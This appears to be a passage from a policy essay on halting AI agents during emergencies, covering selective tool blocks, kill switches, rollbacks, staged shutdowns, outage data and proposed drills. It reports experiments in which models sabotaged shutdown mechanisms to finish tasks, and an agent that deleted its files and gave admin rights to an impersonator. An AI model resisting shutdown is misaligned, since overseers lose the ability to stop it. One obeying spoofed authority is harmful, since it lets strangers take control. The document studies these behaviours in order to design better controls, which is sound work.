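For the purchasing agents, the most attractive option is to disable one tool, provided somebody can limit the block to cancellations of orders with one supplier. The marketplace can do that for the half of the orders it handles. For the rest, 1,500 deployers would each have to change a setting, or the supplier would have to stop accepting automated cancellations.

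Read-only mode is cruder but still lets agents do useful work. An agent that can't cancel an order can read the contract, draft the cancellation and leave it for a person to approve. A deployer could apply this mode to everything its agents do and lose only the last step of each task.

These measures leave gaps because an agent runs in several places at once. Perez distinguishes six: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. After the model stops, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. If a deployer cuts off a tool, the program may try another route. An order to stop an agent therefore has to specify the place where the harm occurs. For cancelled orders, this is usually the connection to the supplier or marketplace.

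The control also has to be outside the model. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues on 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the command to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The experiments were artificial, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Perez also cites a more realistic benchmark in which resistance was about 16%, still too high for a safety control. A provider that put its agents in read-only mode by telling them not to change anything would be relying on this kind of obedience.

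Agents can also be too obedient. In another case Perez cites, an agent deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If agents accepted curtailment orders sent as ordinary messages, anyone who could imitate the authority could stop a competitor's agents.

Engineers have worked out designs that meet many of these objections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning, escalate from slowing the agent to isolating it and then terminating it, and can redirect it without ending the whole job. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides intervention into smaller steps, such as pausing an agent, narrowing what it may do or deferring an action. One step can lead to another,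 as when a deferred action that nobody approves in time becomes a rollback. Selective stopping looks feasible for a single agent whose deployer has built these controls. An authority would need such controls in the agents of thousands of firms, and they would all have to respond to the same order.

### Kill switches, rollbacks and unfinished work

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the traditional emergency tools suit agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when a certain event occurs, so its designers must foresee and define that event, but agents work in situations that nobody planned for. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state if an agent has done something irreversible.

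One of their own examples supports the first point but also suggests a way round it. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact the company's security team when told that it was a computer program. Nobody would have written a trigger for the offer to deliver in person. But a rule that blocked any sale below cost would have stopped those losses without anyone foreseeing why Claude might make them. Grid operators likewise rely on frequency, which they can act on without foreseeing why it might change. The objection is therefore stronger against triggers that describe a model's misconduct, such as most of those in the AI Kill Switch Act, than against triggers that measure an effect.

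The point about rollbacks is harder to answer, because some actions can't be undone. The *Five-Plane* design requires a checkpoint (a stored copy of the agent's state) and a log of everything the agent has done since. To go back, the software runs a compensating action for each step, "if available". A deleted draft is easy to restore, and a cancelled order can be reinstated if the supplier agrees and still has the goods. But no compensating action can undo an email that told a supplier's bank about the supplier's supposed troubles.

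*The Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects, and says this may be the deployer, the platform or both. Shared responsibility tends to lead to disputes afterwards unless a contract settles who is responsible for what. A provider who stops the model from outside that environment normally can't reverse what the agent has done.

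Stopping agents can also cause harm. If 600,000 tasks start each hour and each takes three minutes, about 30,000 are in progress at any moment, and an abrupt shutdown interrupts all of them. The amount of harm depends on how far along each task is.

In the purchasing surge, agents cancel 125 orders a second. If each agent cancels its old order two and a half minutes after starting and places a replacement 30 seconds later, then at any moment 18,750 agents have started but not yet cancelled, and 3,750 have cancelled but not yet placed a replacement.

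| How the agents stop | Further cancellations | Buyers left with no order |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 3,750 |
| After finishing the tasks they have begun | 18,750 | 0 |
| At once if they haven't cancelled, otherwise after the replacement | 0 | 0 |

An abrupt stop leaves 3,750 firms without their goods. A staged withdrawal, which accepts no new tasks but lets current ones finish, avoids that but costs the supplier another $37.5 million in orders. The third method avoids both harms, but only if the software can identify which step each agent has reached. This is a practical reason to require checkpoints just before and after any action that is hard to reverse. Whoever runs the agent's program could add them, but a provider that sees only calls to the model would have to guess which step the agent had reached.

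Chemical plants have long faced this problem, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Perez notes that American workplace law lets a dangerous operation wind down in "a safe and orderly manner", even under a court order to stop. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that a person can halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that state. Gardhouse and colleagues add that providers must design these controls, while deployers have no clear duty to put them into practice. The duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an agent that buys chairs would probably not count as high-risk.

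Perez also suggests reducing the need for rollbacks by delaying the moment an action becomes final. A bank might hold a transfer before settlement, or a storage service might keep deleted files recoverable. If purchasing contracts made every automated cancellation provisional for an hour, buyers could withdraw all 150,000 cancellations once they learned that the report was false. He would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and exempt cases where waiting is itself dangerous.

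### What outages have shown

There is little measured evidence on what happens when AI services are lost, and little of it concerns agents. *AIDA* (2026) provides the most useful evidence. It records 709 disruptions at 17 AI vendors and compares them with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. During OpenAI's outages, developers released 32% fewer new private trading programs than usual, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 52%. Across all the vendors' outages, programs already running traded at 99% of their normal rate.

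This is probably because developers use AI to write the programs, which then run without it. Purchasing agents call a model at every step, so they would stop at once without one. The finding still supports keeping simple software as a reserve, because work that no longer needed a model carried on.

*AIDA* also found that releases rebounded after disruptions. They recovered on the third day after a disruption began, and in the hours after an outage they ran at about twice their normal rate, although that estimate is very uncertain. A similar rebound among agents would add load to a restored service while it was working through its backlog.

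Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 shows how a backlog can prolong a failure. Engineers repaired the original fault, in the address records of a database service, in about three hours, but full recovery in the affected region took around 14 hours. The system that manages Amazon's servers had fallen so far behind that it could not catch up until engineers limited incoming work. The outage involved ordinary cloud software, but many agents and models run on such clouds, and the same backlog problem would arise when a withdrawn model returned to service.

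### Drills, and a test of partial stops

Practice would expose some of these problems before an emergency does. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. This is only one case, and the publicity about the death may have mattered more than the campaign. Airline pilots train constantly and are required to abandon every unstable landing approach, but Perez cites a finding that they abandon only about 3% of them. Drills make people better at stopping, but don't remove their reluctance to interrupt something that will probably turn out fine.

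Past withdrawals could provide some evidence without a drill. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023, argues that a sudden loss of access gives a cleaner measure of a model's effect than gradual adoption does. It follows the developers from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Researchers could study the Fable 5 suspension in the same way, by comparing Fable 5's business customers with those of a model that stayed online. They would need the customers' records of late, abandoned and half-finished tasks, which no one has published.

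A planned exercise would give clearer answers. A provider and a few hundred volunteer deployers could agree to lose a model for two hours on unannounced days. Each volunteer would first rank its tasks and state how long each could wait. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would lose the model at once, and the others would lose it in stages. The organisers would count the urgent tasks that finished on time, the tasks left halfway, and the hours needed to clear the backlog. On some days they would also plant a false report about a dummy supplier and record how often the fallback made the same mistake as the original.

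If the staged group finished nearly all its urgent tasks on time, an authority could order a partial stop without causing a second emergency. If many urgent tasks failed despite the ranking, there would be a stronger case for letting each deployer control its own switch, because a central order might do as much harm as the surge. If the fallback usually repeated the planted mistake, a provider would need a reserve from outside its own models.
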